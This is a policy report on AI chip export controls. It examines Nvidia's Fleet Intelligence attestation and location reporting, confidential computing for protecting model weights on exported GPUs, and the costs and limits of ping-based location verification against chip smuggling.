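The agent runs attestation once a day by default. It requests signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to NRAS, which compares them with the manifest and returns a pass or a fail for the dashboard. The operator can also start a check on demand. According to Nvidia's *Configuration* guide, the interval can be as short as five minutes, and the operator can turn the checks off. At the default interval, a chip could pass on Monday morning and be trucked away that afternoon, and the dashboard would not show a missed check until Tuesday.

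Fleet Intelligence offers attestation only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. It can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and since version 1.4 it can also monitor the even older A100. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide, attestation applies to systems that are not running in confidential-computing mode, which keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use.

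This leaves out the chips in many known smuggling cases. The Florida indictment concerned A100s, H100s and H200s, for which Fleet Intelligence can show only what the server's software reports. Host software can make mistakes even when nobody is cheating, and Nvidia had to correct the inventory in version 1.3 because it listed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. Coverage should improve as operators replace older hardware. The GB300s that Megaspeed reportedly imported in November 2025 are Blackwell chips, so Fleet Intelligence could attest them if the operator enrolled them.

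### Whether Fleet Intelligence reports location

In an early report on the software, in December 2025, Reuters said that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. In The Standard's version of the story, an Nvidia official said that the software would use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers and would be about as accurate as other internet-based location services. It would come first to Blackwell chips, and Nvidia was looking at options for older ones. Customers could choose whether to install it.

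Nvidia's own announcement that month did not mention timing, but described a dashboard where customers could view their GPUs by "compute zone", a group of machines enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. Tom's Hardware inferred from this that the software could detect where the hardware was.

A compute zone in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not prove where a machine is, because the customer chooses it. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* describes compute zones as groups that the customer creates, for example one for each data center, state or country. A new machine appears as "Unassigned" until the customer puts it in a group. Nvidia changed the procedure in version 1.4, and according to its *Inventory* guide, the agent now supplies the zone. But the agent only passes on a label that the operator typed during enrollment. According to Nvidia's *Usage* guide, the label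 is optional, and the operator can overwrite or erase it later. An operator in Shenzhen could type "Kuala Lumpur", and the dashboard would list the machine under that name.

Fleet Intelligence stores some kind of location. Nvidia renamed two data fields from "geoLocation" and "computeZoneGeoLocation" to "location" and "computeZoneLocation" in version 1.9, according to the release notes in its *Fleet Intelligence* documentation. The notes do not explain how the service fills these fields. It may use what the operator enters, or it could estimate a country from the internet address of the incoming connection. The description of a machine in the agent's code, published in pkg.go.dev's *machineinfo* (2026) for version 1.2.1, contains neither a location nor a public internet address, but Nvidia's servers would see the address of any connection anyway. An operator could easily defeat such an estimate,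 because the agent has a standard setting for sending its traffic through a proxy, another computer whose address Nvidia would see instead.

The timing feature that Reuters described does not appear in the release notes up to version 1.9 or in the guides to the agent's commands and settings. Nvidia probably has not released it, although it could be running on Nvidia's side without public documentation. As documented, Fleet Intelligence shows where the operator says a machine is. That is enough for maintenance, since an honest operator has no reason to mislabel its own data center, but it is poor evidence against a smuggler.

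### Why silence is ambiguous

An even easier option for a smuggler is not to install the agent, since the GPU works just as well without it. An operator who enrolled before diverting the hardware can withdraw a machine with one command, which stops the agent from sending anything more to Nvidia.

Fleet Intelligence records when each machine last reported, so a seller with access to the dashboard could see that a server stopped reporting on a certain date. The reason would be harder to find. The server might have broken down, moved to a network without internet access, gone into storage or been taken to China, or the operator might have switched to other monitoring software.

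A chip's failure to report is strong evidence of smuggling only if honest owners enroll almost all of their chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that smugglers hold 50,000 of a million exported chips and enroll none of them. If honest owners enroll 30 percent of their chips, 715,000 chips don't report, and only 7 percent of those are smuggled. If honest owners enroll 99 percent, only 59,500 chips don't report, and 84 percent of those are smuggled.

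This is the main argument for making enrollment compulsory. Voluntary monitoring can still help an honest cloud provider notice that its equipment is missing, and it might catch a careless thief who leaves the agent running. Even then, Nvidia could not use the software to shut the chip down.

Compulsory enrollment would also change how smugglers behave. A front company that runs a genuine cloud business abroad could enroll all its servers, list their location as Malaysia and have them pass attestation every day from China. Near-universal enrollment would reveal which chips are missing from the system, but finding chips that pass attestation from the wrong country requires an independent location check.

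In October 2026, MIT Technology Review asked Nvidia whether its Fleet Intelligence software could be used against smuggling, and Nvidia replied only that diversion was insignificant. By December, Huang was telling the Senate that the software helped against smuggling, but he did not propose making it compulsory.

### Making monitoring a condition

The quickest way to require monitoring is through the sales contract, which would need no new law. Nvidia or a server builder could require each buyer to enroll its chips within, say, 30 days of delivery and keep them reporting. Fleet Intelligence already has features that would help. Since version 1.5, customers have been able to request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia, and Nvidia's *CLI guide* explains how to verify the report. Customers can also let another organization view their data, as Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*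 describes.

The seller could then compare the report with its own sales records. If it sold a customer 1,000 chips and the report lists 600, the customer has 400 to account for. The signature shows that the report came from Nvidia's service and that nobody altered it afterward, but the operator assigns the compute zone labels in it. The seller also needs to know how many chips it sold, and Nvidia's count for Megaspeed was reportedly far too low.

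Like vetting, a contract becomes less effective with each resale. The seller would usually punish a breach by refusing further sales, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud provider but matters little to a shell company that plans to place one order and disappear.

Nvidia could also reach later owners by reserving repairs, technical help and new software for chips that are enrolled and pass attestation. Anyone who keeps a GPU for several years will probably want some of these, whether or not they signed a contract with Nvidia. But this sanction works slowly, because a smuggled chip can keep running on the software it already has. Buyers of smuggled chips probably don't expect official support either. Withholding drivers would hurt them more, but Nvidia would have to stop offering drivers freely, which would inconvenience honest customers. Withholding security fixes would be a mistake,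 because it would leave known flaws in the chips whose attestation reports regulators most want to trust.

BIS could instead write monitoring into export licenses, which often carry conditions already. A company that broke the condition would face government penalties, not just a dispute with its supplier. This option has become more useful since the November 2026 rule, because more exports now need a license. It would still miss exports that need no license and chips exported before the condition applied. BIS would also need staff to follow up on machines that stop reporting. If 1 percent of a licensed fleet of 100,000 chips were silent at any time for ordinary reasons, BIS would have 1,000 chips to ask about even if none had been smuggled.

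Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it would require high-end chips to have "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) describes three ways to comply with the current draft: data center inspections, company attestations, or location signals from the chip itself. A company attestation here is presumably a company's own statement of where its chips are, without cryptographic proof. A law that accepted such statements would add little to the end-user certificates that sellers already collect. MIT Technology Review considered location signals the hardest of the three to get around. In November 2026, the bill was one of three on chip security that senators might add to the annual defense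 authorization act.

A license condition looks like the best near-term option. BIS can impose it without waiting for Congress, and violating it carries a heavier penalty than breaching a contract. Whichever option the government chooses, it should decide in advance what happens when a chip stops reporting, because otherwise compulsory enrollment would only produce more unexplained gaps. For example, an operator might have two weeks to restore the connection or explain the gap, and would otherwise have to admit an inspector.

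### Foster's account of what Nvidia said in private

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers including Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster says that Nvidia took a different view in private. In an interview published on November 12, 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had discussed technical safeguards with him and said "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they "never put anything in writing". He also said he had not asked the representatives why Nvidia wasn't adopting such tools voluntarily. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account.

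The account is plausible, although it comes only from Foster, who cosponsors the bill and has an interest in showing that it is practical. Nvidia had reportedly demonstrated a location feature by December 2025, and one of its officials had explained how it would work. Foster is also well placed to follow a technical conversation, since he worked as a particle physicist and designed computer chips. When he told Reuters earlier that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, the independent experts Reuters consulted agreed.

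MIT Technology Review wrote that the private admission went further than anything Nvidia had made public, but this may understate what the company has said. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports location verification, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based verification "technically feasible to develop".

The remark to Foster leaves unclear what Nvidia believes it can do. The bill would accept inspections and company statements as well as signals from the chip, and almost any company could manage the first two. Software that estimates which country a cooperative customer's chip is in is also much easier to build than software that withstands an owner trying to deceive it. Nvidia could honestly call the easier software feasible while the industry association doubted the harder kind. The association's word "untested" is harder to reconcile with a feature that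 Nvidia had already demonstrated, although a private demonstration is not a test against smugglers.

Foster wants to go beyond monitoring. Reuters reported that his earlier plan would have directed regulators to write rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU and verify that license before the chip can connect. A chip that stayed silent, never requesting authorization, would then be unable to connect. But a failure in the licensing system would also stop the chips of honest owners, and whoever issued the licenses would have a power over the hardware that critics would call a kill switch.

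## Encrypting data and models on exported hardware

An operating license like the one Foster proposes would cover everything a chip does. American AI companies that put their own models on hardware abroad have a narrower worry, which is that someone will steal a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without restrictions and strip out its safety measures. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages such deployments by promoting the export of whole AI systems, including models, to allied countries. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that local employees, data center operators or foreign governments could try to get at the weights once the models are abroad.

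### From the disk to the GPU

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk and data on a network. But a processor has to decrypt data to work on it, and on a standard server the operator's administrators can then read it in memory. Confidential computing prevents this by running the work in a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer. The server's main processor, the CPU, encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator's software never holds. Since most AI computation happens on the GPU, the protection has to cover the GPU too.

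Nvidia began shipping confidential computing in July 2023, first on the H100. The older A100 lacks it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and Blackwell GPUs both encrypt data passing between CPU and GPU, but only Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026), a firewall protects data in the GPU's own memory, although that data is usually described as encrypted. Storage and outside network connections still need their own encryption, which Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* leaves to the application.

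elsiejang1 surveyed the chips that American AI labs use and found that only Nvidia's GPUs appeared to have confidential computing built in, while Google's and Amazon's own AI chips did not. At the time, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, before any GPU supported it.

### A protected session

The operator first switches the GPU into confidential mode, restarts it and assigns it to a confidential virtual machine. The GPU's driver, which runs inside that machine, then agrees on a session key with the GPU's firmware through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each side keeps a secret number and sends the other a value computed from it. Each can then compute the same key from its own secret and the value it receives, but an eavesdropper who sees only the two values cannot. The GPU must then pass attestation before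 programs can run on it.

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and puts it in a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer. The operator can read this buffer but will find only ciphertext. The GPU copies the data into its protected memory and decrypts it. Each message carries a tag computed from its contents and the session key, and both sides count the messages. Decryption fails if the operator alters a message, because the tag no longer matches, or resends an old one, because the count is wrong.

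The GPU then computes on unencrypted data behind its firewall. It encrypts the results before sending them back through the bounce buffer, and the virtual machine passes them to the user over a separate encrypted connection. Shutting down the virtual machine or resetting the GPU destroys the session keys.

### Releasing a model to an approved data center

Suppose an American AI company wants to run its model in a local operator's data center near Kuala Lumpur. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, studies a similar problem. According to elsiejang1, it assumes that attackers fully control the machines running the model.

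Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the procedure. The company builds and signs the software for the virtual machine, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy listing the conditions for releasing the decryption key. The operator receives the encrypted weights and starts the virtual machine. A verifier then sends a nonce, and the virtual machine returns signed evidence about the CPU, the GPU and its own software. If the evidence matches the policy, a key server sends the key over a secure channel, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory.

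An operator who altered the software to save a copy of the weights would change its measurement and get no key. But the company probably has other conditions in mind that the signed evidence does not cover:

| Condition | Check | What the company relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The GPU is genuine, with approved firmware and settings | GPU's signed report | Nvidia's hardware and keys |
| The virtual machine runs the approved software | CPU's signed measurement | Intel's or AMD's hardware and keys |
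| The evidence is recent | Nonce | Cryptography |
| The server is in the approved data center | Cloud provider's location or ownership record, if there is one | The provider's word |
| Only approved people use the model | Login and access rules | The customer's policy and a contract |
| They use its answers lawfully | None | A contract |
| The service stays online | None | The operator's contract |

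Location is harder to verify. The company could release the model's key only to chips on an approved list, but a listed chip produces the same evidence after someone moves it. Moving a server does require switching it off, which destroys the session keys and forces the operator to ask for the model's key again. The company can refuse if it knows about the move.

A large cloud provider can supply more evidence. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* includes the zone where Google reports a virtual machine is running, so a release policy could require a particular zone. Google also publishes a registry of its confidential servers. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research company, a verifier can use the registry to check whether a machine belongs to Google. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger check, which shows that the virtual machine's attestation and evidence from a security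 module on the provider's platform come from the same physical machine. All of these checks depend on the provider's honesty, so they suit a model owner who trusts Google but not every technician in the building. They would do little to stop a small operator from diverting its own servers, because the operator would be supplying the evidence about itself.

The company must also decide who runs the key server. Nvidia's procedure puts it on the premises, and Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says the design does not address the danger of a compromised key-release administrator. For exported hardware, keeping the key server in the United States would be safer. According to elsiejang1's summary, RAND, a research organization that published a report on securing model weights in 2024, wanted keys for frontier models to be generated inside the protected environment and stored nowhere else. Nvidia's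 procedure does not meet that stricter standard, because the key starts outside the environment.

Physical possession of the hardware weakens all of these protections, and Nvidia does not claim that they withstand sophisticated physical attacks.

### What encryption costs in speed

Early results on the H100 were encouraging. *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found little slowdown in the GPU's own computation and focused on the bottleneck in data transfers between the CPU and GPU. *GPU Confidential Computing* (mohakchugh) reports a total performance loss below 7 percent for most requests to a language model.

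Results for the newer Blackwell chips vary much more. The main measurements come from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, Yin and Wang, and Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). SGLang and vLLM are widely used programs for running language models.

| Measured by | Setup | Workload | Cost of confidential mode |
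|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server, SGLang | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s, patched SGLang | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | 1.5% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, patched SGLang | Same | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard SGLang | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% less output |
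| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, Megatron | Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% more time per step |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | GPT-OSS-120B, limited request rate | 1.1% less output |
| Yin and Wang | B300, vLLM | Gemma-4-26B, generating text | 27.6% less output |

Nvidia advertises up to 98 percent of normal performance, which matches some of its own tests but not the busier ones with short prompts. The other two studies come from people at Confidential.ai and Phala, companies that work on confidential computing, but both report large losses as well as small ones. Yin and Wang ran most tests only once, so their results are better evidence of large effects than of small ones.

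Confidential mode barely slows matrix multiplication, but it does slow data transfers and small operations. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed, while transfers from the CPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 extra microseconds each time the CPU gave the GPU a task. In one vLLM test, the CPU did this about 185 times for each step of text generation, adding about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5.

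Better software can remove most of this slowdown. Bundling many tasks into one submission avoids the repeated delay, and a patch that moves a slow copying job off the main path also helps. With both changes, Asad and Grunseid typically lost about 1 percent or less of performance on a single GPU. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost output in one test by changing a single vLLM setting. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4, which helps operators who often restart the model.

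A rule requiring confidential mode for American models abroad would therefore take little computing capacity from a skilled operator but much more from one using standard software. With 1,000 GPUs, a 3 percent loss equals 30 idle chips, and a 35 percent loss equals 350. Training is harder to assess. Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, and found that the training slowdown came from encrypting traffic between GPUs and that software cannot remove it. Confidential mode also blocks the usual direct transfers between GPUs in different servers, on which large training runs depend. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin systems extend the protection to a whole rack.

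### Diverted chips and hidden workloads

Confidential computing can protect an American model from an operator with physical access to the server, but it does not stop the operator from using the chips. Encryption therefore makes a diverted server less valuable only to a buyer who wanted the encrypted model on it. In Nvidia's procedure, the operator configures the GPU's confidential mode, so a smuggler can leave it off. A company in Shenzhen with 1,000 diverted B200s could run its own models on them, or any model whose weights are free to download, at full speed. If it wanted privacy, it could turn confidential mode on and use its own keys.

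American companies could encrypt every model they run abroad without reducing the number of chips that reach China. Confidential computing gives them good reason to feel safer about putting a valuable model in an approved data center, but it does little to justify approving a doubtful buyer.

Encryption can also make end-use checks harder, because a tenant can hide its work from the cloud provider just as a model owner can hide its weights. Nvidia acknowledges that infrastructure providers cannot trust a tenant's workload to be benign. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents GPUs to a front company that is training a model for a Chinese military institute. In confidential mode, the cloud company cannot read the memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia also turns off the performance counters, which might reveal what a program is doing, and limits the server's management controller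 to basic information about the card's health. The cloud company might therefore be unable to tell an auditor what the GPUs were doing.

The cloud company still knows who pays, how many GPUs they rent and for how long. It can also measure electricity use, which Asad and Grunseid found is nearly as high for a busy GPU in confidential mode as outside it. This information helps the company estimate how much computing a tenant does, but not what the computing is for. Confidential mode therefore makes it more important to check the customer's identity and ownership before renting out the chips. It also complicates BIS's rule against self-blinding. Offering a standard security feature is hardly willful avoidance, but a provider that ignored warning signs about a tenant could not use the encryption as an excuse.

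An American company that serves its model from its own cloud can watch for users who ask for help with weapons or hacking. It has less chance of noticing such misuse if it uses Nvidia's design for running the model on a customer's hardware. The design protects the model's weights, but the customer decides what to log, and Nvidia says the model provider does not see the inputs or outputs.

Attestation partly solves this problem, because it can prove which program is running without revealing the data. An auditor could review a program's source code, record its measurement and later check that the tenant is still running the same version. The program could include logging rules or limits on what it will do. Nvidia expects the parties to agree on logging rules and approved software in advance, and suggests source review or outside audits for more sensitive deployments. Attestation should work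 well for an American model that runs for months in a fixed software package. It suits rented GPUs less well, because researchers change their training code constantly and won't want an auditor to read every version. A general-purpose training program would also have the same measurement whether it was training a model on medical scans or satellite images, so the auditor would have to check the data to tell the two apart.

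## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

In ping-based location verification, a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A front company that forwards an attestation check to a chip in another country therefore adds a delay it cannot avoid.

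### Turning time into distance

Light travels through fiber-optic cable at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so the chip can be no more than about 100 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 500 km of the landmark, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there takes at least 26 milliseconds. A front company couldn't shorten that time by putting a computer next door to the landmark, since the computer would still have to send the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer.

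Brass and Aarne worked out the method for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They suggest using the speed of light in a vacuum if regulators come to worry about radio and laser links, which can carry signals faster than fiber. No signal can travel faster than that, but each reply then narrows down the location less, because a millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to 150 km of distance.

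| Round-trip time | Farthest distance over fiber | Farthest distance at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km | No |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | No |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only with a link faster than fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes |

Brass and Aarne illustrate the method with measured internet delays to a landmark in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, which puts the chip within 933 km of the landmark, and they conclude that it is not plausibly in China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds one way, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, more than three times the true distance. Places in both Japan and China fall within that limit, so the chip could be in either country and someone has to investigate.

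### Signed replies and added delay

The landmark sends a new random number each time, as in attestation, and the chip signs it with its secret key. Without the signature, a smuggler could ship the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Singapore to reply in its place.

Most GPUs can't run this exchange themselves, so the server's CPU relays the messages. An unsigned technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven professors, warns that the CPU must never obtain the GPU's key, because it could then answer without the GPU.

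The reply time also includes the time the chip takes to sign, which the landmark can't separate from travel time. If signing takes 3 milliseconds, the limit on the chip's distance grows by 300 km. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes a security layer that limits this delay by signing the ping and returning it as soon as possible. The landmark times the reply with its own clock, so an owner can't affect the result by changing the clock on the chip's server.

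An owner can always slow a reply down, for instance by sending it through a proxy, but that only widens the circle in which the chip could be. If a chip in Shenzhen waits 20 milliseconds before answering the Singapore landmark, its round-trip time rises from at least 26 milliseconds to at least 46, and the limit on its distance rises from 2,600 km to 4,600 km. The delay makes it even harder to pass the chip off as one in Malaysia.

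A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the landmark, as long as the key is secret and the landmark is honest. A slow reply can have many causes, so the unsigned outline has each landmark ping the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep only the shortest time.

This protection holds only if the regulator uses reply times as upper limits on distance. Many academic methods instead combine the times from several landmarks to estimate the computer's most likely position, and selective delays can shift that estimate. IAPS cites experiments in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. Export control usually doesn't require an exact position, because a regulator mainly wants to know that a chip is not in a restricted country. For this, Brass and Aarne recommend a simple cutoff, under which any chip that replies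 too slowly to rule out a restricted country counts as unconfirmed.

### Why honest chips can fail

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one example from Brass and Aarne, data from Moscow traveled 11,050 km through Munich and Helsinki to reach New York, which is about 7,500 km away. They also give an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which are less than 900 km apart. At the speed of light in fiber, a chip with that reply time could be up to 35,600 km away, so it could be anywhere on Earth.

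The vacuum limit makes the problem worse. Brass and Aarne ran some experiments with real ping times and thought this limit might fail to confirm honest chips more than half the time. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong that works through a few exercises with the method, also reports frequent false positives.

Calibration can reduce them. The distances between landmarks are known, so pings between landmarks can show how far signals in their region usually travel in a given time. According to the unsigned outline, *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng et al., 2024) draws a curve that covers about 95 percent of these measurements and uses it as the maximum distance. This limit is tighter than the physical one but no longer certain, because about one measurement in twenty came from farther away than the curve allows.

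With calibration, researchers have located computers to within about 100 km in Europe using 80 landmarks and in the United States using 450. That is precise enough to tell most countries apart. But both regions have dense, well-connected networks, and according to the outline, accuracy in the countries that matter still needs testing.

The outline proposes flagging a chip only after consistently slow replies over hours or days, since congestion clears but a diverted chip stays where it is. A chip's past reply times are also useful. If it has answered in 4 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 40, someone may have moved it, although a change of internet provider could have the same effect.

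### Borders and sparse landmarks

The time limit for a chip's reply depends on the distance to the nearest restricted country. Hainan, the closest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 13 milliseconds can't be there, even if the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. A chip in Kuala Lumpur needs only about 3 milliseconds over a direct cable, which leaves 10 milliseconds for indirect routes and signing the reply. This makes Malaysia, which appears in many of the known smuggling cases, easy to check.

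Checking chips in Vietnam is much harder, and Kondi traced smuggling shipments through there too. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a landmark in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show it wasn't in China. Generating the signature alone could take that long. Brass and Aarne describe a similar problem between Gdansk and the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, which are about 100 km apart. The problem is milder for Seoul and Qingdao, which are about 600 km apart.

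A lack of landmarks has the same effect as a nearby border. If the closest landmark is 1,500 km from an honest operator's data center, every reply takes at least 15 milliseconds, and the resulting circle may reach into a restricted country far from the chip. Brass and Aarne think a few landmarks each would be enough for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. They would put one in each major metropolitan area or subregion of East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia. They see no need for landmarks inside China to confirm that chips are elsewhere, so the checks wouldn't have to rely on servers that the Chinese authorities could tamper with.

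### Satellite signals and network addresses

GPS is far more precise, with errors usually of about 3 to 100 meters. But its signals are weak and often don't get through the walls of a data center. Civilian GPS also has no encryption, and researchers at the University of Texas once used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. The chip would also report its own position, so the regulator would have to trust whatever signal the owner let the chip receive.

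Newer satellite services are harder to spoof. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions Satellite Time and Location and the authenticated signals of Europe's Galileo system as possible protection. The unsigned outline proposes authenticated signals as a supplement near borders, where timing is weakest. The owner would have to install an antenna, and the signal would show only where the antenna is, so the regulator would still need evidence that the chips are in the building below it.

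A network address is easier to collect than a satellite signal because every internet connection reveals one, and commercial databases list each address's country. But a proxy or a virtual private network can hide the address. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard from engineers at companies including Intel and Oracle, calls this kind of location check easily spoofed. Timing works better here because the detour through a proxy slows the reply.

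Nearby Wi-Fi routers and cell towers can also place a device to within about 50 to 500 meters in cities, but the chip would need an antenna, and the method relies on public infrastructure that has long been manipulated. Network addresses and GPS are still reasonable checks on a company that is very afraid of being caught. They can also supplement a timing result. For example, a network address in Kuala Lumpur with a reply time that fits Shenzhen is a good reason to ask the company questions.

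### CSET's comparison

The most thorough comparison of these methods is the September 2026 study by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at CSET. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and judged five types by that standard: physical inspections, video inspections, mail-in inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Inventory tools presumably include software such as Fleet Intelligence. Geolocation covers satellite positioning, network-based methods and timed pings.

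Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed pings currently meet all four criteria. The other methods fall short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability. The team then compared the two qualifying methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, calculating what each would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections were not expected to detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed pings in any scenario.

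This is a strong result, but all the scenarios come from one model, so a mistake in how it represents smugglers could affect them all. Measuring detections per dollar also favors pinging, because a failed ping only gives BIS a lead, while an inspector who finds an empty rack has evidence. CSET therefore recommends using pings to find suspicious chips and inspections to follow up.

Pinging's advantage over inspections should grow as companies export more chips, because a landmark can check many thousands of chips for little more than the cost of checking a few, while inspectors have to travel to every new data center. The CSET team warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. They expect the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says no one can know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter.

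Avellar and Grunewald are more positive about timed location checks, rating them as highly effective, equal to on-site inspections and better than video inspections, and less invasive than either. They would use them as a continuous first check and bring in inspectors when something looks wrong.

### How evasion would show

The simplest way to interfere with the check is to delay a chip's replies, but the delay is noticeable. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) notes that a slowed chip would have a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe. A few slow chips prove little, because internet routes can be indirect. But if all of one customer's chips are slow while other data centers in the same city reply quickly, that calls for an explanation from the customer.

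Faster private connections are a greater threat because they make a distant chip look closer than it is. They matter most for calibrated limits. Suppose calibration shows that signals in a region usually cover 50 km per millisecond of round-trip time. A reply after 20 milliseconds then suggests that the chip is at most 1,000 km away, but over a direct line it could be 2,000 km away. A private fiber line cannot exceed the physical limit of 100 km per millisecond. Regulators can therefore use the physical limit for places like Malaysia, where there is a wide margin for error, and keep the less certain calibrated limit for places near a border. Brass and Aarne say that route traces and internet providers' records could reveal a connection that doesn't match the customer's declared network.

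An attacker could also take over a landmark and make it report false times. In one experiment, manipulating a third of the landmarks shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues designed BFT-PoLoc to stay accurate when some landmarks report false times. Requiring two landmarks under separate control to confirm each chip's location would also help. A landmark that reports false times to its neighbors would stand out during calibration.

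Stealing the chip's key would defeat the check completely, just as it would defeat attestation. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that, according to Nvidia's documents, the key is on the chip itself, where it is very small and difficult to remove. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, are less confident that keys will stay secret when the attacker has the hardware, and propose identifying GPUs by their physical characteristics instead. Their prototype recognized GPUs it had seen before with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and telling a million chips apart is much harder. A copied key might be detectable if two machines used it at once, or if the chip seemed to be in two distant places on the same day.

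Brass and Aarne accept that a determined government could get around a timing system, but they expect one to deter companies that fear exposure and to catch some careless smugglers. A registry of where each chip belongs would make deception harder, because a smuggler would have to make a chip's reply times fit its registered location every time, rather than just make the chip seem to be somewhere outside China.

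### The H100 prototype and the cost

Developers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the demonstration used Google cloud servers as landmarks, so a real system could probably rent many of its landmarks too. The prototype shows that an existing chip can answer timed challenges, but not whether the system can withstand a deceptive owner, because no one was trying to deceive it in the demonstration.

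*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100 appears to have protection against firmware rollback, but that it is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary. The report rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but estimates that it would take two to four years. Avellar and Grunewald include the method among those that could be ready in about a year, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months. The estimates differ partly because a firmware update is quick and a new chip design takes years. The short estimates are believable for a system meant to catch careless smugglers, but one that can resist tampering by a government laboratory may have to wait for new hardware.

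Avellar and Grunewald estimate that firmware development would cost under $1 million and the landmark network $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network range matches the 100 to 500 servers, at roughly $25,000 each a year, that Transformer attributes to IAPS. Brass and Aarne's original estimate was much lower, at under $1 million to set up the whole system and run it for several years, because they assumed fewer servers and a much lower price for each. They assumed several dozen landmarks at most, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 40 landmarks would cost $900,000 over three years.

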